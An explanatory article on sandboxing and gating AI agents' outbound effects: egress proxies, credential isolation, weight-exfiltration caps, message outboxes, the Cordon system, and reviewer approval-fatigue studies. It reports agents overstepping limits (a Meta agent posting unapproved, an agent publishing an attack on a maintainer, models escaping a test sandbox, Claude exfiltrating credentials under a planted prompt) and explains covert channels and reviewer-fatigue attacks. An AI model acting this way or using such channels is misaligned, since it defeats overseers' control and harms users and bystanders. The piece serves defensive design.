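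In OpenAI's example of what a limit on HTTP methods can stop, a user asks Codex to fix a reported bug, and the report contains a script that posts the project's latest commit message to an outside server. If the proxy allowed only methods for reading data, it would refuse the POST. But a GET request can also carry data out in its address, as in the earlier example of a search for a customer's phone number, so the limit is better at preventing large uploads and submitted forms than small leaks. It also breaks some harmless operations, such as downloading a Git repository over HTTPS, because Git sends a POST request to do so.

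### A permitted address and the wrong account

In the Cowork case, Claude uploaded a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The request carried the attacker's API key, but the proxy checked only the destination. The files went through because `api.anthropic.com` was on the allowlist.

Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant". The grant covers every function and every account at the address, because a program in the environment can use any account it has a key for.

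Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine to intercept traffic to the API. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the token Cowork issued for that session, so an attacker's key no longer works. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sender.

Putting this proxy inside the machine is a compromise. Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program, so the check has to happen where the request's origin is known. But this puts the proxy closer to the agent than it would be outside the machine. Anthropic says only two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if an agent gained full control of the system inside.

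The allowlist proxy that Anthropic wrote itself failed, while the parts it took from elsewhere, such as the software that runs the virtual machine, held up. This is a reason to use a widely tested proxy where one will do the job.

For other services, a team can narrow the agent's access by permitting only certain addresses on a site. GitHub's firewall, for example, can restrict the agent to one organisation's pages. If a product needs to upload files to the same address an attacker would use, the rule has to cover the account as well as the address, because the key determines which account receives the files.

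### Credentials the agent can use but not read

A proxy can also attach a credential to a request after the request leaves the sandbox. Claude Code on the web does this for Git. Inside the sandbox, Git logs in to a proxy with a limited credential used only for that purpose. The proxy checks the request, including whether a push goes to the configured branch. It then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

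GitHub uses the same approach for agents in its workflows. A proxy holds the token for the language model, and a gateway in a separate container holds the credentials for the agent's tools. The agent can still misuse these services, for example by pushing harmful code to its own branch. But an attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the credentials and use them elsewhere.

GitHub's agents also need the compilers and other programs on the host machine. The service gives them a read-only view of the machine's disk, with empty folders in place of selected paths. The agents could still read a credential stored anywhere else on the disk.

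In Codex cloud, setup scripts can use secrets and have full internet access, and Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from the agent but not from the packages that the setup scripts install. If the malicious package in the build example ran its code during setup, it would have both the secrets and full internet access.

### What a log can reveal

GitHub's system records destinations at the firewall, model requests at the proxy and tool calls at the gateway. A log should include permitted requests as well as refused ones, since Cowork's proxy permitted the upload that leaked the files. The log should also be stored where the agent can't edit it.

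Such a log is more useful for reconstructing an incident than for noticing one. Anthropic points out that if a malicious tool result leads an agent to send out data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. An alert for a new destination would also have missed the Cowork upload, because Cowork routinely contacts that address. An alert for an unfamiliar account might have caught it, but only if the proxy recorded which account each request used.

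### The 24-of-25 exercise

Credential isolation and egress limits don't depend on recognising an attack. This mattered in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, in which a deceived employee pasted in a prompt that told Claude to encode cloud credentials and send them out. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have followed them too. It concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, because they apply no matter who gives the instructions.

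This conclusion is inferred from how the controls work, because Anthropic doesn't report repeating the exercise with them in place. The 24 successes are good evidence about this particular prompt, whose success rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to nearly 100%, but they don't show how often such deception works in general. An egress rule would also have to be narrow, because an attacker could have named a large file-sharing site as the destination if the allowlist had included one.

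### Capping how much leaves

A gate can also limit how much data leaves. To protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, Anthropic introduced limits in May 2025 on the rate at which data can leave the systems that store them. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The limits, called egress bandwidth controls, were introduced along with a stricter set of security measures. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and more experimental than the other measures. These controls may eventually lead to keeping the weights on networks with no outside connection.

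The limits make use of the size of the weights. Sending S bits at R bits per second takes S/R seconds. Anthropic doesn't publish its caps, so the rates here are only illustrations, as is the size of 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, for a set of weights:

| | At 10 gigabits per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 18.5 days | 185 days |
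| Customer database, 500 megabytes | 0.4 seconds | 7 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Password, 20 characters | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond |

A cap on its own only slows the theft, which gives people time to notice and stop it. If the security team needs three days, or 259,200 seconds, the rate has to stay below 1.6 × 10¹³ bits / 259,200 seconds, or about 62 megabits per second. The cap also has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes. A hundred machines that may each send 10 megabits per second could remove the weights in under four and a half hours, and in less time if the thief compresses the weights first.

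These limits don't protect a password. A twenty-character password takes up 160 bits, so it would leave in under three minutes even at one bit per second, which is too slow for an agent to do useful work. The limits partly protect the customer database. A slow rate would delay its removal by only an hour or so, but a limit of 10 megabytes per session would stop most of it from leaving in one session. Ten thousand records of a kilobyte each would still fit within that limit.

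In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its model weights were several terabytes in size and that its caps on outbound data make theft slower and easier to detect, partly because employees monitor jobs that send out unusual amounts of data. The caps were still among the ten controls it listed in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the later report. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the caps work. To set the caps, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

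### What remains open

Package registries are hard to do without, but malicious packages get in through them. An allowlist can't separate good packages from bad ones on the same registry, and Miasma's packages came from the expected place with valid signatures. Registries also accept uploads, so a program with an attacker's key could publish stolen data as a package, much as Claude uploaded files in the Cowork case. An internal copy of the registry that only serves downloads prevents such uploads. But the software that provides the copy can also have flaws, and OpenAI (2026) found that its models had escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in this kind of package proxy.

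Decrypting web traffic doesn't reveal everything either. If a program encrypts data before sending it, the proxy can remove only the outer layer of encryption, and what remains looks like random characters. Even simple encoding, as in the February exercise, can defeat a filter that searches for the text of a known key. A proxy could block anything it can't read, but it would also block many images, archives and compiled programs. Even when the text is readable, finding out where the agent got it requires a record of the agent's sources.

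Lampson's doubt that anyone could identify every channel applies here too. An agent allowed to read 1,024 pages on one site can convey 10 bits each time it picks a page, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Sixteen requests, each for an ordinary, permitted page, can therefore send a 160-bit password to someone who can see the site's traffic. The timing of requests can also carry a signal. The allowlist limits who can receive these signals. Adding random delays or limiting the number of requests slows the signals, but also slows legitimate work.

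A strict allowlist also blocks work that the user wants done. Builds fail when an installer tries to download a file from an unlisted site, and tests fail when they call an outside service. OpenAI's documentation says that finding the right domains may take trial and error. After its models escaped, OpenAI put stricter controls on its infrastructure and accepted that research would be slower. In companies with less at stake, people may keep widening the list until the complaints stop. Claude Code makes it easy to widen the list by asking the user about each new domain, but the user may know no more about an unfamiliar domain than about an unfamiliar command.

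Allowlists work particularly badly for research tasks, because nobody knows in advance which sites will have the answer. By default, Codex searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains, so the agent can read widely without contacting the sites. Its search terms still go to OpenAI, though, and the indexed pages can still contain hostile instructions. A team that needs live pages can give the browsing to a separate agent that has no private files or credentials. That agent can still leak whatever is in its instructions, so whoever writes them has to leave out customer names and other confidential details.

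## Holding messages and service updates before they are sent

Unlike a web request, a message can often wait, because an agent can usually finish its work without knowing whether an email has gone out. That gives a gate time to check the whole message. When the agent asks to post a comment, send an email, close a ticket or change a record in an online service, a separate component usually stores the request in an outbox until a rule, a model or a person releases it.

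The component that releases messages has to be separate from the agent, because an agent that holds the email password can skip the outbox and send the message with a few lines of Python. In a working outbox, only the releasing component has the password. The agent has a tool that adds requests to the queue, and a network allowlist blocks other ways of sending them.

### From request to release at GitHub

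GitHub Agentic Workflows has an outbox called safe outputs. Suppose a software project uses an agent to sort incoming bug reports. The person who sets up the workflow lists the kinds of output the agent may request, such as comments and labels. The agent gets a tool for each kind and a read-only token for the repository.

When the agent calls the comment tool, the server behind the tool checks the form of the request and adds it to a file before anything appears on GitHub. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent gets back an identifier that "acknowledges recording, not execution success". The agent may therefore tell its user that it posted a comment that a later check rejects. The tool also refuses texts such as "test", so an agent trying it out doesn't use up its allowance.

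Other jobs take over once the agent has finished. GitHub's *Security Architecture* and GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) set out the steps:

1. A second model reads the queued requests, any proposed code changes and the agent's original instructions. It looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. It can't write to GitHub either. If it finds a threat, the run ends and nothing goes out.
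2. The releasing job checks the form of each request and counts the requests of each kind. If there are too many, it rejects the batch.
3. It cleans the text.
4. It checks the destination and refuses any other repository that the configuration doesn't list.
5. It replaces placeholders with real issue numbers.
6. It makes the change, using a token with only the permissions that this kind of change needs.

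By default, an agent can open one issue and post one comment per run, and the comment can go only to the item that triggered the run. The person who sets up the workflow can raise these limits or let the agent choose where to comment.

Cleaning handles text that has an effect when GitHub displays it. An "@" before a username normally notifies that person, so GitHub disables most of these mentions to stop an agent from alerting many strangers. It also removes hidden comments, as well as links to sites outside an allowlist, because a link's address can carry data out when a reader clicks it.

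These steps run without human review. GitHub notes that safe outputs may automatically publish text or even merge pull requests. A project that wants human approval can apply GitHub's protection rules to the job that releases the outputs. Those rules can require a named reviewer or a waiting period.

The same arrangement works for other services. In an example from GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs*, an agent drafts a Slack notification, and a job that holds the Slack credential sends it after the agent finishes. For Linear, a service for tracking tasks, the configuration fixes which task the agent may comment on, so an attacker who takes over the agent can change the comment's text but not which task it is posted to.

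A release can partly succeed. If the third of five requests fails, the first two stay in place. For example, if GitHub creates an issue and then can't attach a file to it, the issue remains without the file. An agent can make one request depend on another, so that a comment announcing an update goes out only if the update succeeded.

GitHub also acknowledges that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content while staying within its limits. For example, a polite comment that tells a user to delete the wrong folder would pass the fixed rules because it has the right form, contains no secret and goes to the right place. The second model might catch the mistake.

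There is a more serious gap when the agent can read private material and write in public. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reported an example disclosed in July. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, described labels that record which repository each piece of data came from, but the system did not yet use them to block leaks. By October 2026, GitHub's specification listed a default restriction on moving private data to public places. The person who sets up a workflow can turn it off, except in strict mode.

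### Checking a whole task before release

Labels of this kind are central to Cordon, the research system that Chen and colleagues published in June 2026. Cordon treats everything an agent does for one task as a transaction, a term from databases for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Each transaction has three phases:

- Prepare: the agent works. Its file changes go into a shadow copy, which later commands read as if it were the real folder. Its messages and service updates go into an outbox.
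- Validate: Cordon checks the file changes, the waiting messages and the sources of both together.
- Commit or abort: if the task passes, Cordon moves the files into the real folder and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards the files and cancels the messages.

Chen and colleagues state the condition for committing a task T as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

Cordon may commit a task only if the task is valid under the constraints, its external effects are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still discard its file writes and deletions. The constraints cover what the user currently wants, what the agent has authority to do, and what policy permits. They apply at release, so a permission withdrawn while the agent was working no longer counts.

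The record of sources is what distinguishes Cordon from a simple queue. In the outage example, where an agent summarises a log containing an API key, Cordon gives each result a label and records each step from one to the next:

log → summary → Slack message

Before sending the message, Cordon follows the arrows back from it to the log. If the Slack channel isn't authorized to receive material derived from that secret, Cordon blocks the message, even if the key appears nowhere in the text. The rule is deliberately broad, so it also blocks a harmless summary of the same log. Someone can approve the message, but the approval covers only that message and that channel, for a limited time.

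Recording sources is easy when a command reads one file and writes another. It is harder when a language model writes the text, because anything the model has read so far may have influenced it. If the record includes everything the model has read, the system will hold many harmless messages, but if it includes less, it may leave out the source that matters.

Each entry in the outbox also has an idempotency key, to keep Cordon from sending a message twice. If the computer crashes just after Cordon sends a message, Cordon doesn't resend it on restarting unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed. If the outcome is unclear, Cordon marks the message for someone to investigate. Cordon can roll back its own file changes in a few milliseconds, but it can't recall a sent message.

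### Forty-five risky workflows

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in areas such as coding, office work and customer support. Each one led the agent into a harmful action that was hard to recognise from any single step. For comparison, the researchers wrote adapters, simplified stand-ins for existing kinds of defence such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output filters:

| | Stopped before taking effect | Caught afterwards | Missed |
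|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters modelled on existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The adapters failed mostly because they lacked information. A filter on outgoing text had no record that the agent had read a secret earlier. A sandbox allowed a clean-up command because the command stayed inside the permitted folder, although it deleted far more files than policy allowed. Monitors that examined the run afterwards found the problem too late.

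The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers built the workflows themselves, combining nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk that Cordon's design addresses. Even if the workflows had been a random sample of risky tasks, 45 successes out of 45 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 8%. The adapters' results don't measure how well any commercial product would do. Only two of the five kinds of risk, or 18 of the 45 workflows, involve sending a secret out, and the other 27 workflows concern changes to files.

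All 45 workflows were harmful, so they can't show how often Cordon stops harmless work. On samples from two standard benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. With Cordon, they completed 90.0% of the tasks in one sample, compared with 87.5% without it, and all the tasks in the other. But neither benchmark measures how often an office worker would have to approve a harmless email.

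When every risky action needed approval and got it, the average task took 31.35 seconds with Cordon, 22.7% longer than the 25.55 seconds it took without it. Rejecting the actions cut the average to 23.64 seconds because the agent stopped earlier. Excluding the time spent waiting for approval, tasks took roughly a quarter less time with Cordon than without it, so the wait must have averaged about 12 seconds per task. A person who read the draft and checked its sources would need longer, and someone away at lunch would take much longer to respond, so the 22.7% figure is a poor guide to the delay in an office.

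Cordon also covers only the tools that pass through it. If a tool can't describe its effects, Cordon either refuses it or lets it run and records the breach. In the second case, the message may already have gone out.

### Tasks that need an answer

An outbox works only while the agent can continue without a reply. GitHub handles the simplest exception with placeholders. An agent that requests a new issue doesn't yet know its number, so it can use a temporary code in a later comment. The job that releases the held updates then replaces the code with the number. A placeholder is enough here because the agent only has to refer to the issue, but it doesn't help when the agent's next step depends on someone's answer.

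Review delays add up in a negotiation, because an agent that asks a supplier for a price can't write its second message until it has read the reply to its first. If a reviewer holds each of ten messages for half an hour, the exchange takes five hours longer, and the supplier may sell to someone else. In live support, a customer may leave after a few minutes of waiting.

GitHub's design suits slower conversations, such as bug reports, where people expect to wait a day between comments. The agent has already finished when its comment goes out, so a reply has to start a new run.

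However, splitting a conversation into separate runs means that nobody can abort it as a whole. If a check finds a problem in the fourth message, the first three have already been sent. Harm can also build up across messages that look innocent on their own. Suppose a buyer's agent tells a supplier that €50,000 is too much, then that €45,000 is still too much, and then that €42,000 would be possible. Each message is ordinary bargaining, but together they reveal roughly what the buyer is willing to pay. A gate that checks each message without the earlier ones can't detect this.

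Some tasks require the agent to act on a service to find out how it responds. For example, an agent repairing a connection to a payment service may have to send a request to see the error. Using a test version of the service, with no real money in it, removes most of the danger, but there is no test version of a customer or a supplier.

When a conversation can't wait for review, a person can approve limits in advance instead of individual messages. A company might let its agent offer discounts of up to 10% and require it to hand the conversation to an employee for anything larger. Software can enforce the limit if the agent has to enter the discount in a separate field. It can't reliably do so if the offer is in free text, because "we could probably go a little lower" is a promise that contains no number to check. The company can also limit which files the agent can read, so that it can't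 reveal what is in the others.

### Drafts, delays, caps and templates

Four measures are common for messages that can wait, and a gate can combine them:

| Measure | What happens to the message | What it is good at stopping | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | It waits until a person sends it | Messages nobody wanted, wrong recipients | Someone has to read it |
| Delayed sending | It goes out after a set time unless someone stops it | Mistakes that people notice quickly | It goes out if nobody looks |
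| Cap | It goes out unless the agent has reached its limit | Floods of messages | The first message may do the harm |
| Pre-approved template | It goes out if it uses approved wording | Leaks and invented promises | It can't answer an unexpected question |

If the reviewer does nothing, a draft stays unsent, but a delayed message goes out when the delay ends. A draft is therefore safer for a reply that discusses a customer's medical records. A delay makes more sense for an appointment reminder, because failing to send it also does harm.

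GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a setting that shows the full text of every comment, issue or message an agent would have produced, without sending them. It can apply to one kind of output while others go out normally. This is useful for trying out a new workflow, but unlike a draft, the previewed text can't be sent later. To publish, the user has to turn the setting off and run the agent again, and the model may write something different the second time.

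How well a cap works depends on what it counts. GitHub's default of one comment applies to each run, so a workflow that starts whenever someone opens an issue can still post 500 comments if an attacker opens 500 issues. A daily cap would stop that. Counting messages can also understate their reach, since one email to a mailing list may have thousands of readers.

Templates limit how much an agent can disclose as well as what it can promise. An agent that chooses one of eight approved messages conveys at most three bits with its choice, since 2³ = 8. Sending a 160-bit password that way would take 54 messages, while a single free-text comment could contain the whole password. A template with a large "additional details" field loses most of this protection. Even a strict template needs a check on the recipient, because "Your test results are ready" reveals something if it goes to the wrong person.

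### An unapproved post at Meta

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent did the analysis, then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Information reported the incident, citing internal messages and an incident report, and Meta confirmed it.

According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an AI agent posted a wrong answer that only one engineer was supposed to see. An employee followed it, and for almost two hours other employees could view company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. The company said that nobody had mishandled user data, that the agent had done nothing except answer a question, and that the post was labeled as automated.

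Holding the answer as a draft fits this case best. If the agent could only have put its answer in an outbox, the post would not have appeared without the engineer's consent. The exposure might still have happened, because the engineer could have found the answer convincing and posted it. The Verge notes that it is unclear whether the engineer had planned to share it.

A delay would have helped only if the engineer had received a notice and looked at it in time. A cap would not have helped, because a single post caused the trouble. A strict template would have blocked the advice but also made the agent useless for answering technical questions. Cleaning the text or tracing its sources probably wouldn't have helped, since the reported problem was an error and not a leak.

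The forum was also internal, so a gate at the edge of Meta's network would not have held the post. This agent needed a gate between the engineer's session and everyone else in the company. Exposing the data also required an action by an employee, and a second check on that action could have stopped the exposure even with the wrong advice on the forum.

Holding messages as drafts protects nobody if the user doesn't want to read them. In February 2026 another agent published an attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, who had rejected the agent's code. The maintainer describes this in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The agent's anonymous operator said they had run it in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts to protect their personal data. The sandbox didn't protect the maintainer, because the agent could still publish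 on its own blog.

The operator also said they had not reviewed the post. Nobody has verified that account, and the maintainer estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction. An outbox would have been easy to add, but the operator had already chosen not to act as a reviewer. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

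## Who reviews, and how attention falls as requests pile up

The operator of the matplotlib agent had chosen not to review its posts. People who do agree to review may also stop reading requests after enough harmless ones. This decline in attention as approval requests accumulate is called approval fatigue. Command checks cause the most fatigue because they produce the most requests, but an effect gate that produces too many will also tire its reviewer.

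### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people review an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, since only the displayed text had changed.

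The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier that replaces most prompts in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two combinations follow from the totals:

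| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a person had reviewed only the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, and had done no better than these testers, they would have caught 6, or about 5%.

Fatigue only partly explains why the testers did worse than the classifier. They approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so they would still have done far worse if they had stayed that alert throughout. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared much about a project that wasn't theirs.

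That second possibility is one reason 13.6% may not apply to developers working on their own code, who have something to lose. But knowing about the evaluation could instead have made testers more careful than usual. Fatigue also may not explain all of the decline from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, so the later results may overrepresent them.

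The classifier's 89% also calls for caution, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Auto mode did far worse on Ji and colleagues' deliberately ambiguous tasks. A classifier can also catch more by blocking more, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default.

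The company also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, using a model to grade each one for harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action, such as deleting rows from a production database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

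### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Most commands are harmless, and a perfectly careful reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic puts the share who allow every shell command at 5%. Another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allow nearly as much because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

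Developers give similar accounts of themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may just be tired or in a hurry. A harness that learns rules from its user's clicks could make those approvals permanent.

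Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions much more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't establish the cause, but it offers little support for awareness training as a remedy.

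### Whether larger units get better reviews

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. One possible explanation is that people review better when they have one large thing to judge. If so, that would favour effect gates, which can present the finished result of many commands at once.

The rejection rates don't support this. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different library or want a smaller change. Nobody knows what share of the plans were flawed. Comparing the two kinds of review would require planting the same harm in both and counting how often people found it.

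Some evidence suggests that people also review finished work badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes had one that made them fail. Participants readily noticed the defects that made checks fail but often missed the others, even while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. The study tested programming errors rather than leaks, but a leaked password in a diff is similar to the defects people missed because it doesn't make a test fail.

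In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers said that large or multi-file changes were hard to review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review. The figure for the rest was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

More encouragingly for effect gates, developers in the same survey who inspected diffs were less likely to wave through four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. A diff may give them something concrete to check, or careful people may inspect more diffs. The researchers leave others to test the hypothesis that previews of effects improve decisions.

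The closest measurement of people judging effects comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Each of the 18 actions came with a plain description that included the data, recipient or amount involved, and seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required.

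This is much higher than 13.6%, but the two figures aren't comparable. Yan's participants reviewed only 18 requests, more than a third of which were overreach. Overreach also isn't always harmful, since someone who approves $12 of unrequested travel insurance may want it. In that group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, while only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

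None of these studies measured how often people find a harmful change among those waiting to leave an environment. The argument for asking people to review changes at that point is therefore that they see more relevant information and are asked less often. Whether this makes them better at detecting harm is still unknown.

### Why attention falls

Vigilance decline, one of several failures of attention that psychologists have studied, is the loss of attention during a long watch for something that seldom happens. A developer who watches an agent's output scroll past, ready to step in, is keeping this kind of watch. More than half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they supervise agents this way. According to Anthropic, experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often.

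In many vigilance experiments, the signal appears only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with medical screening, where the image stays in view until the examiner moves on. A permission prompt also stays in view until the reviewer answers, so a reviewer who misses something usually had time to notice it.

Habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that keeps repeating, is a better fit for prompts. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) asked students to install and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks, using an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and the students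 had to pass a quiz on these permissions before they started.

The analysis covered 102 students, who saw about five warnings a day. At first they refused 87% of the risky apps, but after three weeks only 64%. The rate fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

Installing a risky app harmed no one in either group, so the students may have learned that the warnings didn't matter, but this doesn't explain the difference between the groups. In a companion experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, attention partly recovered overnight. The students also started from a much higher rate than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they knew exactly which four things to refuse. A gate could show its reviewers a similarly short list, such as new recipients, deleted files and changed permissions.

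Routine notifications can also wear down people's responses to security warnings. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that the effect is smaller when warnings look or work differently from notifications. If a gate shows the same yes-or-no box for a temporary file and for an email to 4,000 customers, its reviewer learns to click through both. Changing the design may restore attention, but it doesn't give the reviewer more information about the email.

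People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. People who seldom find anything become more willing to answer that nothing is there. They also answer faster and look at fewer objects, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains.

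Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and it is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including responding more slowly and working in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms.

These experiments used images, and reading a command or a diff is a different task. But harmful actions are rare among an agent's requests too. Anthropic's testers faced both repeated requests and a low rate of harmful ones, so their results can't separate the two effects.

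An attacker can also tire a reviewer on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to present harmful actions under harmless-looking summaries. For example, hidden instructions could make an agent ask for 60 trivial permissions before the one the attacker wants.

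### Fewer requests at the boundary

Checking actions at the boundary of a sandbox removes most permission requests, because commands that stay within the sandbox's limits can run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. It doesn't describe the tasks behind that figure, and the figure doesn't measure whether the sandbox reduced harm.

OpenAI has gone further with Auto-review, which gives the remaining requests to a model. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company:

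| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Asked to cross the boundary, and Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests to cross the boundary would have interrupted someone. The sandbox handled about 93% of the actions, and Auto-review handled nearly all the rest. Trębacz and colleagues note that the proportions depend on the work and how the user configured the sandbox.

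This kind of filtering also makes dangerous requests a larger share of those that remain. If the seven refused requests were the only dangerous ones, they made up 0.07% of all actions but about 1% of the boundary requests. The user saw only three requests, all of which a model had already found suspicious. In principle that should ease the rare-target problem, but the user now depends on the model, because they never see a harmful request that it approves.

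In Yan's study, people often approved an action even after a model had picked it out for them to check, which is a reason not to expect too much from filtering alone. In one group, a model let 8 of the 18 actions run and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time, slightly more than the 40% among people who had to review every action. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the comparison doesn't test what happens after hundreds.

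### A model placed at the boundary

Auto-review is a second Codex agent that only decides whether to allow requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, these include requests for blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and commands that need to run outside the sandbox. Auto-review therefore sits where an effect gate would, but part of its work is still a command check, because it approves commands to run outside the sandbox based on a prediction of what they will do.

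The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it can use those outputs to trace a detail such as a job number back to an earlier result, but hostile text in that result could also mislead it.

As in auto mode, the agent receives the reason for a refusal and an instruction not to work around it. Three refusals in a row, or 10 within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can override a refusal for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer may refuse it again.

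OpenAI tested the reviewer mostly on synthetic cases. Recall here means the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer refuses:

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection leading to remote code, stolen secrets or uploads | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% |
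| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

The third figure appears only in a footnote. OpenAI says most of the additional misses weren't serious and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer. The last test is more lenient, because it counts a whole run as caught if the reviewer would have refused at least one action in it. These figures aren't comparable with the 89% from Anthropic's study, which used different commands.

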